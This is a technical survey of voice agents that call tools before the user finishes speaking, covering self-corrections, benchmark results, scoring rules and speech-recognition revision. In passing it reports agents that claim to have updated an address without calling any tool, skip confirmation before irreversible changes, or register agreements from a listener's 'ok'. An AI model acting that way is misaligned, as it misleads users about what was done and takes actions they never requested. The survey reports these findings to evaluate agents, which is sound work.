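# Acting before the user has finished: early commitment in voice and language agents, and how to revise it

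## Why systems start before the user has finished

A voice agent is a program that takes spoken requests and answers aloud. Many voice agents can also do tasks such as searching for flights, booking a table or turning down the heating. They do these tasks by making tool calls, which are requests to outside software with named arguments such as a destination or a date. Most agents wait until the user's turn is over before making any tool calls. A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk, up to the point where the other may respond. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that make early calls, which are tool calls sent while the user is still speaking.

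Systems start early to save time, but people correct themselves mid-sentence. Suppose a user says, "Find a flight to Rome on June 1, sorry, Milan, on June 3." After eight words the agent has a city and a date, which is enough to search for flights, but both are wrong.

### Waiting for the turn to end

*Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (Kennington, Lison and Schlangen, 2025) describes the five modules of the traditional design. Speech recognition turns the audio into text. Language understanding turns the text into a structured meaning, such as "action: find flight, destination: Milan". A dialogue manager picks the next action, language generation chooses the words of the reply, and speech synthesis speaks them. In many current agents, one large language model does the work of the three middle modules. An agent with a separate recogniser, language model and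 synthesiser is called a cascaded pipeline, or cascade.

A tool call makes the chain longer. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a baseline with five steps. The recogniser finalises its transcript, the language model reads it and chooses a tool, the tool runs, the model runs again to write the reply, and the synthesiser speaks it. Each step needs the finished output of the one before, so the user waits for the total time of all five.

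None of this processing starts until the system has declared an endpoint, the moment it decides the user's turn is over. Older systems waited for silence. Skantze and Schlangen (2009), in *Incremental Dialogue Processing in a Micro-Domain*, put the usual silence threshold at 750 to 1,500 milliseconds.

The tutorial *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) gives a rough total delay of 1.6 seconds, with 400 ms for recognition, 800 ms for the language model and 400 ms for synthesis. If the synthesiser starts on the first sentence while the model is still writing the second, the wait for the first sound drops to about 900 ms. All of that saving comes from the output side, and the language model still waits for a final transcript. The estimate also doesn't include any tool calls.

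Measured waits are longer. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines of a truck carrier to three agents that negotiate freight rates, and timed the silence as a listener would hear it. The median wait for a real answer was 2.6 seconds with the Pipecat framework and 3.1 seconds with LiveKit, both cascades. It was 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech without separate stages. A tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds for each agent, more than any difference between the three. That figure is approximate, because the language model chose when to use a tool, and those lines may have been harder in other ways. Starting tool calls before the user finishes can reduce this added time, but not the roughly 1.4 seconds of GPT-Live's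 wait that the audio spent on its round trip through OpenAI's service.

### Working on partial hypotheses

In an incremental system, each module starts processing before the utterance is finished. It works on whatever fragment it has and passes on a partial hypothesis, which is its current guess at the words or meaning. Kennington and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Hand me the green book on the left." The robot could extend its arm at "hand", move it towards any green book at "green book", and choose one book at "on the left".

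The drawback of starting early is that the system's guesses can change. Skantze and Schlangen built a system, NUMBERS, to which users dictated digits. In their example, the recogniser first outputs "four", then replaces it with "forty" after a little more audio. The recogniser and every module that has already used "four" must then take it back. The next word is "five", which makes the number forty-five. Each word is provisional, meaning the system may still revoke it, until the recogniser commits to it by treating it as final.

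NUMBERS could acknowledge a group of digits about 200 ms after the user paused. In a test of 128 dialogues, eight people each dictated eight sequences to NUMBERS and eight to a version that waited for the whole number. They preferred NUMBERS by 9 points to 1, but did not complete significantly more tasks with it. The study and its vocabulary were both very small, and speed may not be the only reason for the preference. Skantze and Schlangen suspect that the acknowledgements encouraged people to dictate in convenient chunks.

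How much time a tool-calling agent can gain by starting early depends on how much of the user's turn is left once the request is clear. In *Heard Enough to Act*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 26,694 synthetic dialogues and marked, for each tool call, the earliest point at which the speech so far determined the tool and all its required arguments. The median point came 1.36 seconds before the end of the turn, and in a tenth of cases it came at least 6.6 seconds before. But on the tasks of τ²-bench, a public benchmark for tool-using agents, the same procedure gave a median of zero, because those users tended to give the decisive detail last. The gain therefore depends heavily on the order in which people give the details of a request, and scripts written by language models are weak evidence about that.

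The marking also relied on hindsight that a running agent doesn't have. When a later utterance overrode an argument, the procedure repaired the argument or moved the instant back.

Kennington and colleagues point out that developers train language models on complete input, and that the models process words strictly forwards, with no operation for taking back a word already read. To work around these limits, developers commonly feed the model the whole sentence so far at each step: "the", then "the dog", then "the dog barks".

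### How people manage it

People in conversation usually reply in far less than two seconds. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed answers to yes/no questions in ten languages and found that each language's average gap was within 250 ms of the overall mean. That mean was 208 ms, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, with Japanese speakers fastest at about 7 ms and Danish speakers slowest at 469 ms. Yes/no questions are easy to answer, but Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* found much the same distribution across all changes of speaker in a far larger set of telephone calls. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 ms.

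These gaps are too short to compose a reply in. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) collects the laboratory figures: about 600 ms from seeing a picture to starting to name it, 900 ms for a three-word utterance, and around 1,500 ms to begin describing a simple scene. Preparing a reply in advance and then waiting for silence would also be too slow in most cases. By Levinson and Torreira's account, a listener needs about 200 ms to recognise silence, since some consonants contain gaps nearly that long, and another 350 ms to choose between two prepared responses. That makes 550 ms, yet 70 to 82% of speaker changes in the conversations they reviewed came within 500 ms, so the next speaker must usually have anticipated the end of the turn.

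A quiz experiment by Bögels, Magyari and Levinson found evidence that people plan their answer while still listening to the question. Participants heard either "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" or a version with "007" at the end. Their brain activity showed signs of speech production within half a second of the clue, even when the question continued for another second or more. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) reports that participants also answered about 300 ms sooner when the clue came early.

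Evidence from human conversation doesn't support the idea that a machine should act the moment it can. In Levinson and Torreira's model, the listener prepares a reply early but holds it until there are cues that the turn is ending, and is committed only once they speak aloud. Meyer's review adds that people don't always plan as early as they could. In one experiment, speakers could see from the start which pictures they would have to describe, but mostly turned to them only when their partner was about to name the last item. Planning while listening is also slower and more error-prone than planning in silence. People seem to be good at keeping the preparation of a reply separate from starting to speak.

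### Corrections in mid-sentence

In a self-correction, a speaker replaces something they just said. Hough's *Modelling Incremental Self-Repair Processing in Dialogue* (2015) divides self-corrections into the standard three parts: the words replaced (the reparandum), an optional editing phrase (the interregnum) and the replacement (the repair). In the flight request, these are "Rome on June 1", "sorry" and "Milan, on June 3".

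Such repairs are common. Hough reports that Colman and Healey found one repair every 36 words, or every five turns, in ordinary British conversation. In dialogues where one person guided another along a route on a map, they found one every 20 words, or every two and a half turns. The person giving the instructions, whose role is roughly that of someone ordering a flight, repaired their own speech more than the follower did. Both counts come from people talking to each other rather than to an agent. They also include plain repetitions and some repairs by the other speaker, so changes to a city or date are much rarer than these rates.

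An agent can't rely on the editing phrase to detect a repair. In another corpus Hough cites, markers such as "well" or "actually" accompanied 40% of the repairs in which speakers dropped a sentence and started afresh, but only about 14% of those that modified what they had just said. The agent also can't simply delete the replaced words. In one of Hough's examples, "take the oranges to Elmira, um, I mean, take them to Corning", "them" refers to nothing if the agent deletes everything before the repair.

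Here is the flight request again, piece by piece, with the most sensible reading at each point.

| Point | Latest words | Reading so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Find a flight" | flight search | city and date |
| 2 | "to Rome" | flight search, Rome | date |
| 3 | "on June 1" | flight search, Rome, June 1 | nothing, apparently |
| 4 | "sorry" | something was probably wrong | which part, and the new value |
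| 5 | "Milan" | flight search, Milan, June 1 | nothing, apparently |
| 6 | "on June 3" | flight search, Milan, June 3 | whether more is coming |
| 7 | (silence) | flight search, Milan, June 3 | nothing, once the system declares an endpoint |

At points 3 and 5 the request is complete and sensible but wrong. Point 5 is harder to handle, because even an agent that correctly replaced Rome with Milan and kept the date would search for the wrong day. Better speech recognition wouldn't help, because until then the user sounds exactly like someone who only wanted to change the city.

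### Four degrees of early action

How much a wrong guess at point 3 matters depends on what the agent does with it.

The mildest way for a system to start early is to prepare silently. In *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026), while the user talks, one language-model role, the Thinker, runs at intervals and drafts reasoning from the partial transcript. When the speech ends, a second role, the Responder, uses the final transcript and the drafts to complete the answer. A wrong draft wastes only some computing time, provided the Responder discards it.

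The Thinker can also request tools, which allows the second degree, looking something up. *SHANKS* (Chiang et al., 2025) uses a travel agent as its test case. The agent can start the flight search once the destination and date are clear, even if the user is only halfway through speaking. Flight search is a read-only tool, meaning it alters nothing. If the agent searches for Rome at point 3, it has wasted a query and must keep the results out of its answer.

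Speaking is different because the agent can't take back what the user has heard. If it says "Looking at flights to Rome" at point 3, it can only correct that by saying something else. Full-duplex agents can listen and speak at the same time, so they have many chances to make this mistake. An agent can lower the risk by saying something with little content. Peng and colleagues mention a dialogue robot that detects mid-utterance that a request is becoming clear and uses the time for a spoken preface, but waits for the end of the turn to do the lookup. So an agent can decide separately whether to speak early and whether to search early.

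The last degree is changing something in the world, such as booking a ticket. If the user had said "book" instead of "find", an agent acting at point 3 would have bought a ticket to the wrong city on the wrong day. *RASSG* (2026) studies state-changing actions that can be cancelled for a limited time. Other actions are safer not to start early, so the design in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) gives sensitive tool calls special handling. In the freight experiment, the carrier's recorded voice said "ok" while the agent was talking, as people do to show they are listening. That "ok" led to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat and 2 of 15 with LiveKit.

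*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the "commitment boundary" as the moment when an interpretation that was still open to revision becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. This boundary depends on whether there is enough evidence to act, while the endpoint depends on whether the speech has stopped, and the two can be far apart within a single sentence. A flight search can reasonably go out at point 3, while a booking has to wait until at least point 7.

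## What goes wrong, and how to count it

An agent that searches for flights to Rome at point 3 makes an error that a slower agent would have avoided. Acting early introduces at least six kinds of error or makes them more common.

| The agent acts | Example |
|---|---|
| on a misheard word | The user says "transfer forty dollars", the recogniser's first guess is "four", and the agent sends $4. |
| on a truncated request | The user says "call Anna Schmidt", and the agent dials a different Anna after the first name. |
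| before a late condition | The user asks for a coffee maker on a $50 budget, and the agent puts a $99.99 model in the cart before it has heard the budget. |
| before a self-correction | The user says "book a flight to Rome, sorry, Milan", and the agent books Rome. |
| on a request nobody made | The user tells a friend in the room "I might just cancel the trip", and the agent cancels it. |
| twice on one request | The agent books a table from the partial transcript, then books it again from the final one. |

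Some of these are easier to catch than others. A recogniser often corrects a misheard word within moments, although background noise makes it revise its output more often. An agent can also wait to act until it has every required argument. But it gets no such warning of a late condition or a self-correction, as at point 3 of the flight request.

The coffee maker error happened in the tests of *Heartbeat Thinking*. After the system heard the whole budget, it found a $40 product and told the user it had added the cheaper one. But it quoted a cart total of $99.99, because the second search hadn't removed anything from the cart. Similar errors can happen without a tool that changes state. In 4% of the recordings, the system's answer used wrong or outdated results even though it had also made a call with the right arguments.

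The same design shows how an agent could act twice. When the user stops speaking, the scheduler cancels any tool calls that the Thinker has started but not finished, and the Responder resends any it still needs. Repeating a search is harmless, but if a booking reached the airline before the cancellation went out, resending it could leave the user with two tickets.

Timing only partly explains why agents act on requests that nobody made. The carrier's "ok" in the freight experiment was a complete utterance, so an agent that waited for it to end would have heard the same thing.

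### Errors that waiting would not cure

Many failures of voice agents have causes other than starting early. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Each agent spoke with a simulated caller, and both could talk at once. With clean audio, the agents completed 31 to 51% of the tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text. With noise, varied accents and interruptions, the voice agents completed 26 to 38%.

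Scores have risen since. *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, which built the benchmark, reports 67% for an xAI model released in April 2026. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports 52.1% for the same model, so scores from different runs of this benchmark may not be comparable.

Two raters identified the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. They blamed the agent for 77 and the simulated caller for the rest. Of the 77, they attributed 29 to faulty logic, 26 to transcription and 12 to hallucination. In the other 10, the agent stopped responding or ran out of time. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. According to the plain-language summary of *τ-Voice*, agents also failed to ask for confirmation before irreversible changes. Waiting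 longer would fix none of these errors. But the raters had no category for acting too early, so they would probably have classified a premature action as faulty logic.

The benchmark also measured how often agents correctly ignored coughs, "mm-hmms" and remarks to someone else. OpenAI's agent averaged 6%, while Google's and xAI's averaged 54% and 57%. An agent that replies to almost any sound is poorly suited to making early tool calls.

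Agents can also misunderstand a correction that they have heard in full. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tests this in a category called Voice Editing. People who type usually delete their mistakes before sending, but in speech both the mistake and the fix stay in the audio. Of the benchmark's 452 conversations, recorded by 47 people, 117 are in this category. The benchmark involves no tool calls and scores only the model's last reply. The average pass rate for Voice Editing on Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard is 18%. The model has the user's entire last turn before it replies, so these failures are mostly due to misunderstanding, not haste. They are more frequent than in ordinary use because the contributors kept each conversation going until they found a failure. Across all categories, the best spoken-output score rose from about 36% to 48% with GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026.

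Running the same request with and without time pressure shows whether an error comes from haste or misunderstanding. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for interruptions. A simulated user interrupts the agent and adds information that changes the right answer, for example that a drink must have no caffeine. Some agents acknowledged the change but still recommended a caffeinated drink. Others forgot earlier requirements, or dealt with the interruption and dropped the original task. The best of four models passed 48.5% of 200 conversations.

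Modi and colleagues also ran 48 of the conversations with the new information delivered after the agent had finished speaking. Failures across the four models fell from 92 to 55, so about 60% remained without any interruption. The drop of 37 probably overstates the effect of interruption, because a conversation entered the benchmark only after a model had failed it, and a simple rerun would have turned some of those failures into passes.

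### Full-Duplex-Bench-v3

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct evidence on early tool calls. Twelve speakers, some with Korean or Russian accents, recorded 100 requests, mostly on built-in microphones. They read a description of a situation and made the request in their own words. The agents could call simulated services for travel, finance, housing and online shopping, which answered instantly and always in the same way. Of the 100 requests, 66 need one tool call, 18 need two and 16 need three, according to *Duopra* (2026), which reuses the recordings.

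Under the main score, Pass@1, a run passes only if the agent makes exactly the expected calls with the right arguments, so a search for Rome followed by a correct search for Milan fails. The score is oddly lenient on amounts, because GPT-4o judges the arguments and is instructed to accept numbers within 5%. An agent could convert $1,040 when the user said $1,000 and still pass.

Lin and colleagues tested five speech models and a cascade of Whisper for recognition, GPT-4o for reasoning and OpenAI's speech synthesis. This is the share of recordings each one passed, in total and by the type of disfluency in the recording:

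| System | All (100) | Filler (29) | Pause (18) | Hesitation (10) | False start (12) | Self-correction (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 62% | 56% | 70% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 59% | 50% | 60% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 62% | 44% | 60% | 42% | 47% |
| Cascade | 45% | 45% | 44% | 60% | 50% | 18% |
| Grok | 43% | 48% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 41% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 35% |

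A filler is an "um", a hesitation combines fillers with repetition, and in a false start the speaker abandons one request for another.

The numbers of recordings per type are the smallest that fit the published scores. Lin and colleagues write that 21 scenarios contain a self-correction, but all six self-correction scores are fractions of 17. GPT-Realtime's 0.588 is 10 out of 17, and the cascade's 0.176 is 3 out of 17. Neither score is possible with 21 recordings. With 17, a single recording changes a system's score by almost six points. *Heartbeat Thinking* reports a rate of 70.6% for the recordings in which the user changes their mind, which is 12 out of 17, so that group seems to be the same size.

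Self-corrections were the hardest type, with 38 passes in 102 attempts across the six systems. Pauses came next, with 47 in 108.

Gemini Live 3.1 also gave no spoken reply to 22 of the requests, yet it had called tools in 86% of those cases. A user who hears nothing is likely to ask again, and the agent may then repeat an action it has already taken.

### From Rome to Milan

In one recording, the user makes the same two corrections as in the flight request, to the city and the date. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the user had finished, with Rome as the destination, and never recovered. Grok called it 2.47 seconds before the end, also with wrong arguments. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the end and got both the city and the date right.

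The other three systems complicate the case against early calls. Ultravox also made its call early, by 0.18 seconds, but had the right arguments. By then the user had presumably said everything that mattered. Gemini Live 2.5 waited 4.23 seconds and also had the right arguments, although Lin and colleagues write that only GPT-Realtime applied both corrections.

The cascade made its call 1.79 seconds after the user had finished, but it still searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Whisper finalising its transcript before the correction came, so GPT-4o never received the word "Milan". If so, this was a false cut-in, meaning that the system declared an endpoint while the user still had more to say. The cascade started speaking too soon in 33% of cases overall, so false cut-ins were probably common.

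The cascade made its call after the user had stopped speaking, so a tally of calls made before the end of speech would miss it. But the agent chose its arguments from the first part of the sentence, just as Gemini Live 3.1 did. A log therefore has to record both the time of each call and how much of the request the agent had received by then.

In this case, the scores for the spoken replies did not show whether the calls were correct. Grok's reply passed although its call had the wrong arguments, while Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox got the arguments right but failed on the reply. Ultravox had interrupted with a promise to update the user's passport number.

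### Do early calls cause the failures?

Lin and colleagues conclude that self-corrections are hard because models "commit intermediate parameters before the correction arrives". The Gemini Live 3.1 run fits this explanation well, but the scores as a whole support it less clearly.

| System | Called a tool early | Spoke too soon | Passed, 17 self-corrections | Passed, other 83 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
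| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 13.5% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 19.2% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 47% | 49% |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 47.9% | 35% | 42% |
| Grok | 41.6% | 25.5% | 29% | 46% |
| Cascade | not reported | 33.0% | 18% | 51% |

The results only partly fit the theory. GPT-Realtime made the fewest early calls and did about as well on self-corrections as on everything else, while Grok made the most and did 16 points worse on self-corrections. But the two Gemini models called early about equally often, and one lost 23 points on self-corrections while the other lost 2. The cascade had the largest drop, 33 points, but it has no early-call rate to compare.

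With only 17 recordings, these middle rankings don't mean much. A score of 10 out of 17 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36 to 78%, and 6 out of 17 with anything from 17 to 59%. The gap between GPT-Realtime and the cascade is probably real, but the two Gemini models differ by only two recordings.

Subtracting early calls from failures also gives the minimum number of failures that early calls can't explain. GPT-Realtime failed 40 recordings but called early in at most 11, so at least 29 of its failures have some other cause. For Grok, the minimum is 15 out of 57. For the self-corrections alone, the minimum is zero, because every system with a reported rate made enough early calls to account for all of its failures there.

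Calling a tool early is also different from speaking early. Grok called tools early more often than any other system, but it often stayed silent while doing so. Ultravox spoke too soon nearly half the time, and 88% of its responses began with filler such as "Let me check on that".

A proper test would change only when the agent makes the call. *RASSG* comes closest, using the same recogniser and parser for every policy in a simulation on these 100 recordings. It counts stale executions, which are actions that take irreversible effect with a value that doesn't match the user's final request, even if a correct action follows. The rate was already 40% for an agent that waited for the end of the speech, and starting early raised it to 57–86%.

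### Newer models

Later results on the same recordings show little progress on the strict score. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, reran the benchmark in September, and GPT-Realtime passed 61%, almost the same as before. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports 56% for GPT-Realtime-2, the successor to GPT-Realtime, although that model spoke too soon in just 10% of cases. The difference between the two models' pass rates is four or five recordings, which could easily be chance.

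The most useful result in Hu and colleagues' table is for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they ran as a turn-based model. It received each request complete, so it couldn't call a tool early. It scored 97% on choosing the right tools but 72.5% on arguments, and it passed 65% of the recordings. Waiting longer would not have prevented its failures on the other 35%.

*Heartbeat Thinking* compares waiting with early calling more directly, using the same language model to write the final answers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing them, three cascades that waited had pass rates of 63, 67 and 75%, and the two systems that called early had pass rates of 57 and 65%. But the faster early system began its final spoken answer 4.4 seconds after the user stopped, while the cascades took at least 8.1 seconds. With two other language models, the best cascade again beat both early systems, by 13 points with one model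 and 3 with the other.

The cascades differed just as much from one another. With Qwen3.5-397B as the language model, LiveKit passed 75% and Pipecat 43%, though neither made early calls. A poorly configured cascade could therefore lower the pass rate more than early calls would.

This comparison also makes the early systems look better than they are. For Heartbeat, wrong or extra calls count against Pass@1 only when the Responder makes them, so a run can still pass if the Thinker calls a tool with an outdated value while the user is speaking.

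### Why every action must count

Suppose an agent books a ticket to Rome at point 3, cancels it at point 5 and books Milan for June 3 at point 7. The airline's database ends up with one valid ticket, the right one, but the user may have paid a cancellation fee.

Ray and colleagues score a task by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one, and they also check what the agent told the caller. The database comparison lets an agent reach the right result by any route, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It works well enough for agents that wait, but when an agent acts early it can hide the error that matters, because a wrong action followed by a successful repair leaves the same final state as no wrong action. It also misses wrong searches, which don't change the database.

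The self-corrections in *Heartbeat Thinking* show that the scoring rule can reverse a result. In 12 of those recordings (70.6%), the system first made a call with an outdated value and then a corrected one before the user stopped speaking. In one of them, it searched for running shoes, then for hiking boots. The paper counts these 12 runs as successes because the system kept up with the user. All 12 would be failures under the rule in *Duopra*, where a session fails if it executes a call the user later overrides.

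Neither rule is quite right for an agent that acts early. Failing a whole session over a mistaken search for running shoes seems harsh, but booking the wrong flight should still count against the agent even if it later corrects the mistake. The score should treat these errors differently, so the log needs to record more than pass or fail.

Some benchmarks already look at the whole run. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), the judge reads the conversation together with the tool calls and the data they returned, and can require actions to happen in a certain order. *MTVA-Bench* (2026) argues against averaging over turns, because a model that sends a wrong argument in turn three and speaks well afterwards "has still failed the caller". *Prefix Executability* (2026), which studies text agents, checks every call in the sequence, notes the first one that fails, and separately records whether the agent went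 on to finish the task. That last step is worth copying because it distinguishes agents that make no errors from those that recover from them.

For an agent that acts early, a usable log would hold the following for each call:

- when the call started, and how much of the request the agent had received by then
- the tool, its arguments, and whether it is read-only or state-changing
- when the action took irreversible effect, or when the agent cancelled it
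- whether the result reached the user in speech or on a screen

A developer can report final success, wrong searches, stale executions, duplicate actions and wrong statements as separate figures, alongside the time saved. In a single score, a large time saving could offset a few wrong bookings, a trade most users wouldn't accept.

The test requests also have to give the agent a chance to make a mistake. Xu and colleagues describe a direct test in which the user begins a request, the agent prepares a plan, and a later phrase makes part of the plan invalid. If the user states everything once, in a convenient order, the recording can't show whether the agent would withdraw an invalid part of its plan.

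### What 100 clean trials can establish

Suppose a developer runs 100 such tests and finds no stale execution. If the agent's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^100. An agent that makes one wrong booking in a hundred would therefore pass all 100 tests with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. At 10,000 bookings a day, that agent would make about 100 wrong ones.

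The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A hundred error-free trials therefore show that the error rate is probably below 3%. That is enough to reject a bad agent, and may be enough for flight searches. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 error-free trials, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If an agent got all 17 self-corrections in Lin and colleagues' recordings right, the upper limit on its failure rate for self-corrections would still be 16%.

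These figures assume that the trials are independent, but in recorded test sets they rarely are. According to *Heartbeat Thinking*, the 100 recordings cover only 79 different scenarios and come from 12 people. An agent that handles one person's way of correcting themselves will probably handle that person's next correction too, so the real upper limits are higher.

Only trials in which the error could have happened count towards the total. If one request in 50 contains a correction to a city, date or amount, a developer would have to log around 15,000 ordinary requests to collect 299 corrections. Recording 299 requests that each contain a correction is much less work.

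## How often speech recognition revises its partial results

A recogniser replaces "four" with "forty", as the one in NUMBERS did, because it searches for the word sequence that best fits all the sound so far, rather than identifying words one at a time. The fit depends on how well the sounds match and how often such words occur together. After "for-", the best fit is "four", but the next syllable makes "forty" a better one.

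*Stability and Accuracy in Incremental Speech Recognition* (Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues, 2011) describes how these revisions usually happen. The recogniser builds a lattice, a compact representation of the probable word sequences, and outputs the most probable path through it. More speech extends the lattice, and a different path may then become the most probable. In the paper's example, a bus information system first receives "leaving from Hills", where "Hills" is a neighbourhood, and then "leaving from Pittsburgh".

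Later sound can also make a recogniser change words it already had right. Developers train many newer recognisers on complete utterances, then run them repeatedly on a growing recording. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that these changes keep the number of correct words from rising steadily when recognisers are used this way.

Many revisions change only how the text is written. In a Google recogniser that ran on phones, Shangguan, Knister and colleagues (2020) attributed 47.6% of the revisions to capitals, punctuation, spacing and numerals. An agent can ignore a changed capital letter, but not a numeral revision that turns "Call eight" into "Call 800-123-1234". Numerals made up only 1.7% of the revisions.

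### Edit overhead

*Assessing and Improving the Performance of Speech Recognition for Incremental Systems* (Baumann, Atterer and Schlangen, 2009) introduced the standard measures. It describes each change to the output as an "add" or a "revoke", so replacing a word takes one of each. A perfect recogniser would need one add for each word of the final transcript. Edit overhead is the share of all edits beyond that minimum.

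Suppose a user says "forty five", with "forty" lasting from 0 to 0.4 seconds and "five" from 0.4 to 0.8. A recogniser might produce this:

| Time | Output | Edits | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | four | add "four" | 1 |
| 0.3 s | forty | revoke "four", add "forty" | 2 |
| 0.6 s | fortify | revoke "forty", add "fortify" | 2 |
| 0.7 s | forty five | revoke "fortify", add "forty", add "five" | 3 |

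The total is eight edits, and two would have been enough:

edit overhead = (8 − 2) / 8 = 75%

Two further measures are the delay until a word is first correct, counted from when the word starts, and the delay until it is final, counted from when the word ends. Here "forty" starts at 0 seconds and is first correct at 0.3 seconds, so the first delay is 0.3 seconds. The word ends at 0.4 seconds but becomes final only at 0.7 seconds, because "fortify" briefly replaced it, so the second delay is also 0.3 seconds.

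All these measures compare the partial results with the recogniser's own final transcript, so a recogniser that immediately output "fifty" when the user said "fifteen" and never changed it would have an edit overhead of zero.

Baumann and colleagues tested the open-source recogniser Sphinx-4 on 85 German recordings by two speakers. Its edit overhead, the share of edits that were unnecessary, was 90.5%. On average, the recogniser first got a word right 276 ms after the word started, about three quarters of the way through it, and stopped revising it almost exactly when the word ended. It got 59% of words right at the first attempt and never changed them.

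Edit overhead counts all unnecessary edits equally, but some revisions bring the output closer to the final answer and others take it further away. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2023), in *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions*, call a revision effective if it makes the output more correct, ineffective if it leaves correctness unchanged, and defective if it makes the output less correct. In the table, replacing "four" with "forty" is effective and replacing "forty" with "fortify" is defective.

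They applied these categories to a model that labels the words of a written sentence, not to a speech recogniser. One of its tasks was slot filling, marking the words that give details such as a city or date. On this task, 75% of its revisions were effective, 8.5% ineffective and 17% defective, judged against the model's own final labels. If speech recognition behaves similarly, an agent that drops its search at every revision will sometimes drop a correct one.

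### Early remedies

The simplest remedy is to ignore the recogniser's output for the most recent audio, where most of the changes occur, until more sound has arrived. Baumann and colleagues had to ignore the last 530 ms to bring the overhead down to 50%, and the last 1,150 ms to bring it down to 10%.

Delaying each edit until it had lasted for a set time worked much faster, taking 110 ms to reach 50% and 320 ms to reach 10%. In the "forty five" example, a rule that an edit must last 150 ms would suppress both "four" and "fortify", which last only 100 ms each. The system would receive two adds, each 150 ms late, and no revokes. However, a brief wrong guess restarts the wait, so a correct word that keeps disappearing and reappearing may be delayed for much longer.

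Selfridge and colleagues wanted stable results without the added wait, so they used the lattice itself. They tested several rules on recorded calls to a bus information service in Pittsburgh. With a general language model, the results were:

| Which partial results the system uses | Results per utterance | Stable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| the most probable path, checked every 30 ms | 11.6 | 7% | 5% |
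| only those that look like a complete phrase | 6.2 | 37% | 24% |
| only words that every path in the lattice shares | 0.55 | 100% | 55% |
| complete phrases and shared words combined | 6.7 | 40% | 26% |

A partial result is "stable" if it matches the beginning of the final transcript, and "correct" if it matches what the caller said. Words shared by every path the recogniser is still considering can't change later, but they are too rare to rely on alone. They were also wrong 45% of the time, although over 90% were correct when the recogniser only had to choose from a list of street and neighbourhood names.

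*Estimating Word-Stability During Incremental Speech Recognition* (McGraw and Gruenstein, 2012) scores each word by the estimated probability that everything up to and including that word will stay the same. An application can then choose its own threshold, for example a low one for showing text on a screen and a high one for making a payment.

In recordings from Android phones, a word's age, meaning how long it had survived unchanged, predicted its stability better than the amount of sound that had followed it. A word followed by plenty of sound may still have changed a moment ago, and could change again. Adding about 2,000 other features improved the estimates for search queries but barely improved them for dictated messages. Köhn (2018), in *Incremental Natural Language Processing*, also concluded that sophisticated estimates are only slightly better than age.

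McGraw and Gruenstein's output was stable about 75% of the time before any treatment, compared with 7% in Selfridge and colleagues' test. Much of this gap probably comes from different ways of counting. The 75% figure covers every moment of the recording, including long stretches in which nothing changes, and McGraw and Gruenstein note that counting only distinct results would lower it.

Recognisers differ in how long an agent must wait before relying on a word. With Sphinx-4, 90% of words were final within 320 ms of first being correct. But Baumann, Kennington and colleagues (2016) found in *Recognising Conversational Speech* that a word from Google's online service still had a 5% chance of revision after one second. Using only the segments that Google marked as stable made this worse. The late changes came largely from a final re-ranking of the alternatives after the utterance ended. Ignoring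 that re-ranking removed most of them and raised the word error rate for American speakers only from 25.5% to 26.1%.

### Agreement between successive results

Current recognisers still revise their partial results. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that outputs provisional text during speech, then updates the transcript from the complete utterance after the endpoint. An agent that has called a tool early therefore has to check the call's arguments against the final transcript, even if the partial results looked settled.

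A common way to decide which words to trust is to run the recogniser repeatedly and keep the words that successive results share. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (2023) does this with OpenAI's Whisper, which processes whole stretches of audio. Its rule, LocalAgreement-2, confirms the longest prefix that two successive outputs share. Developers can also use agreement to decide when to launch a tool call.

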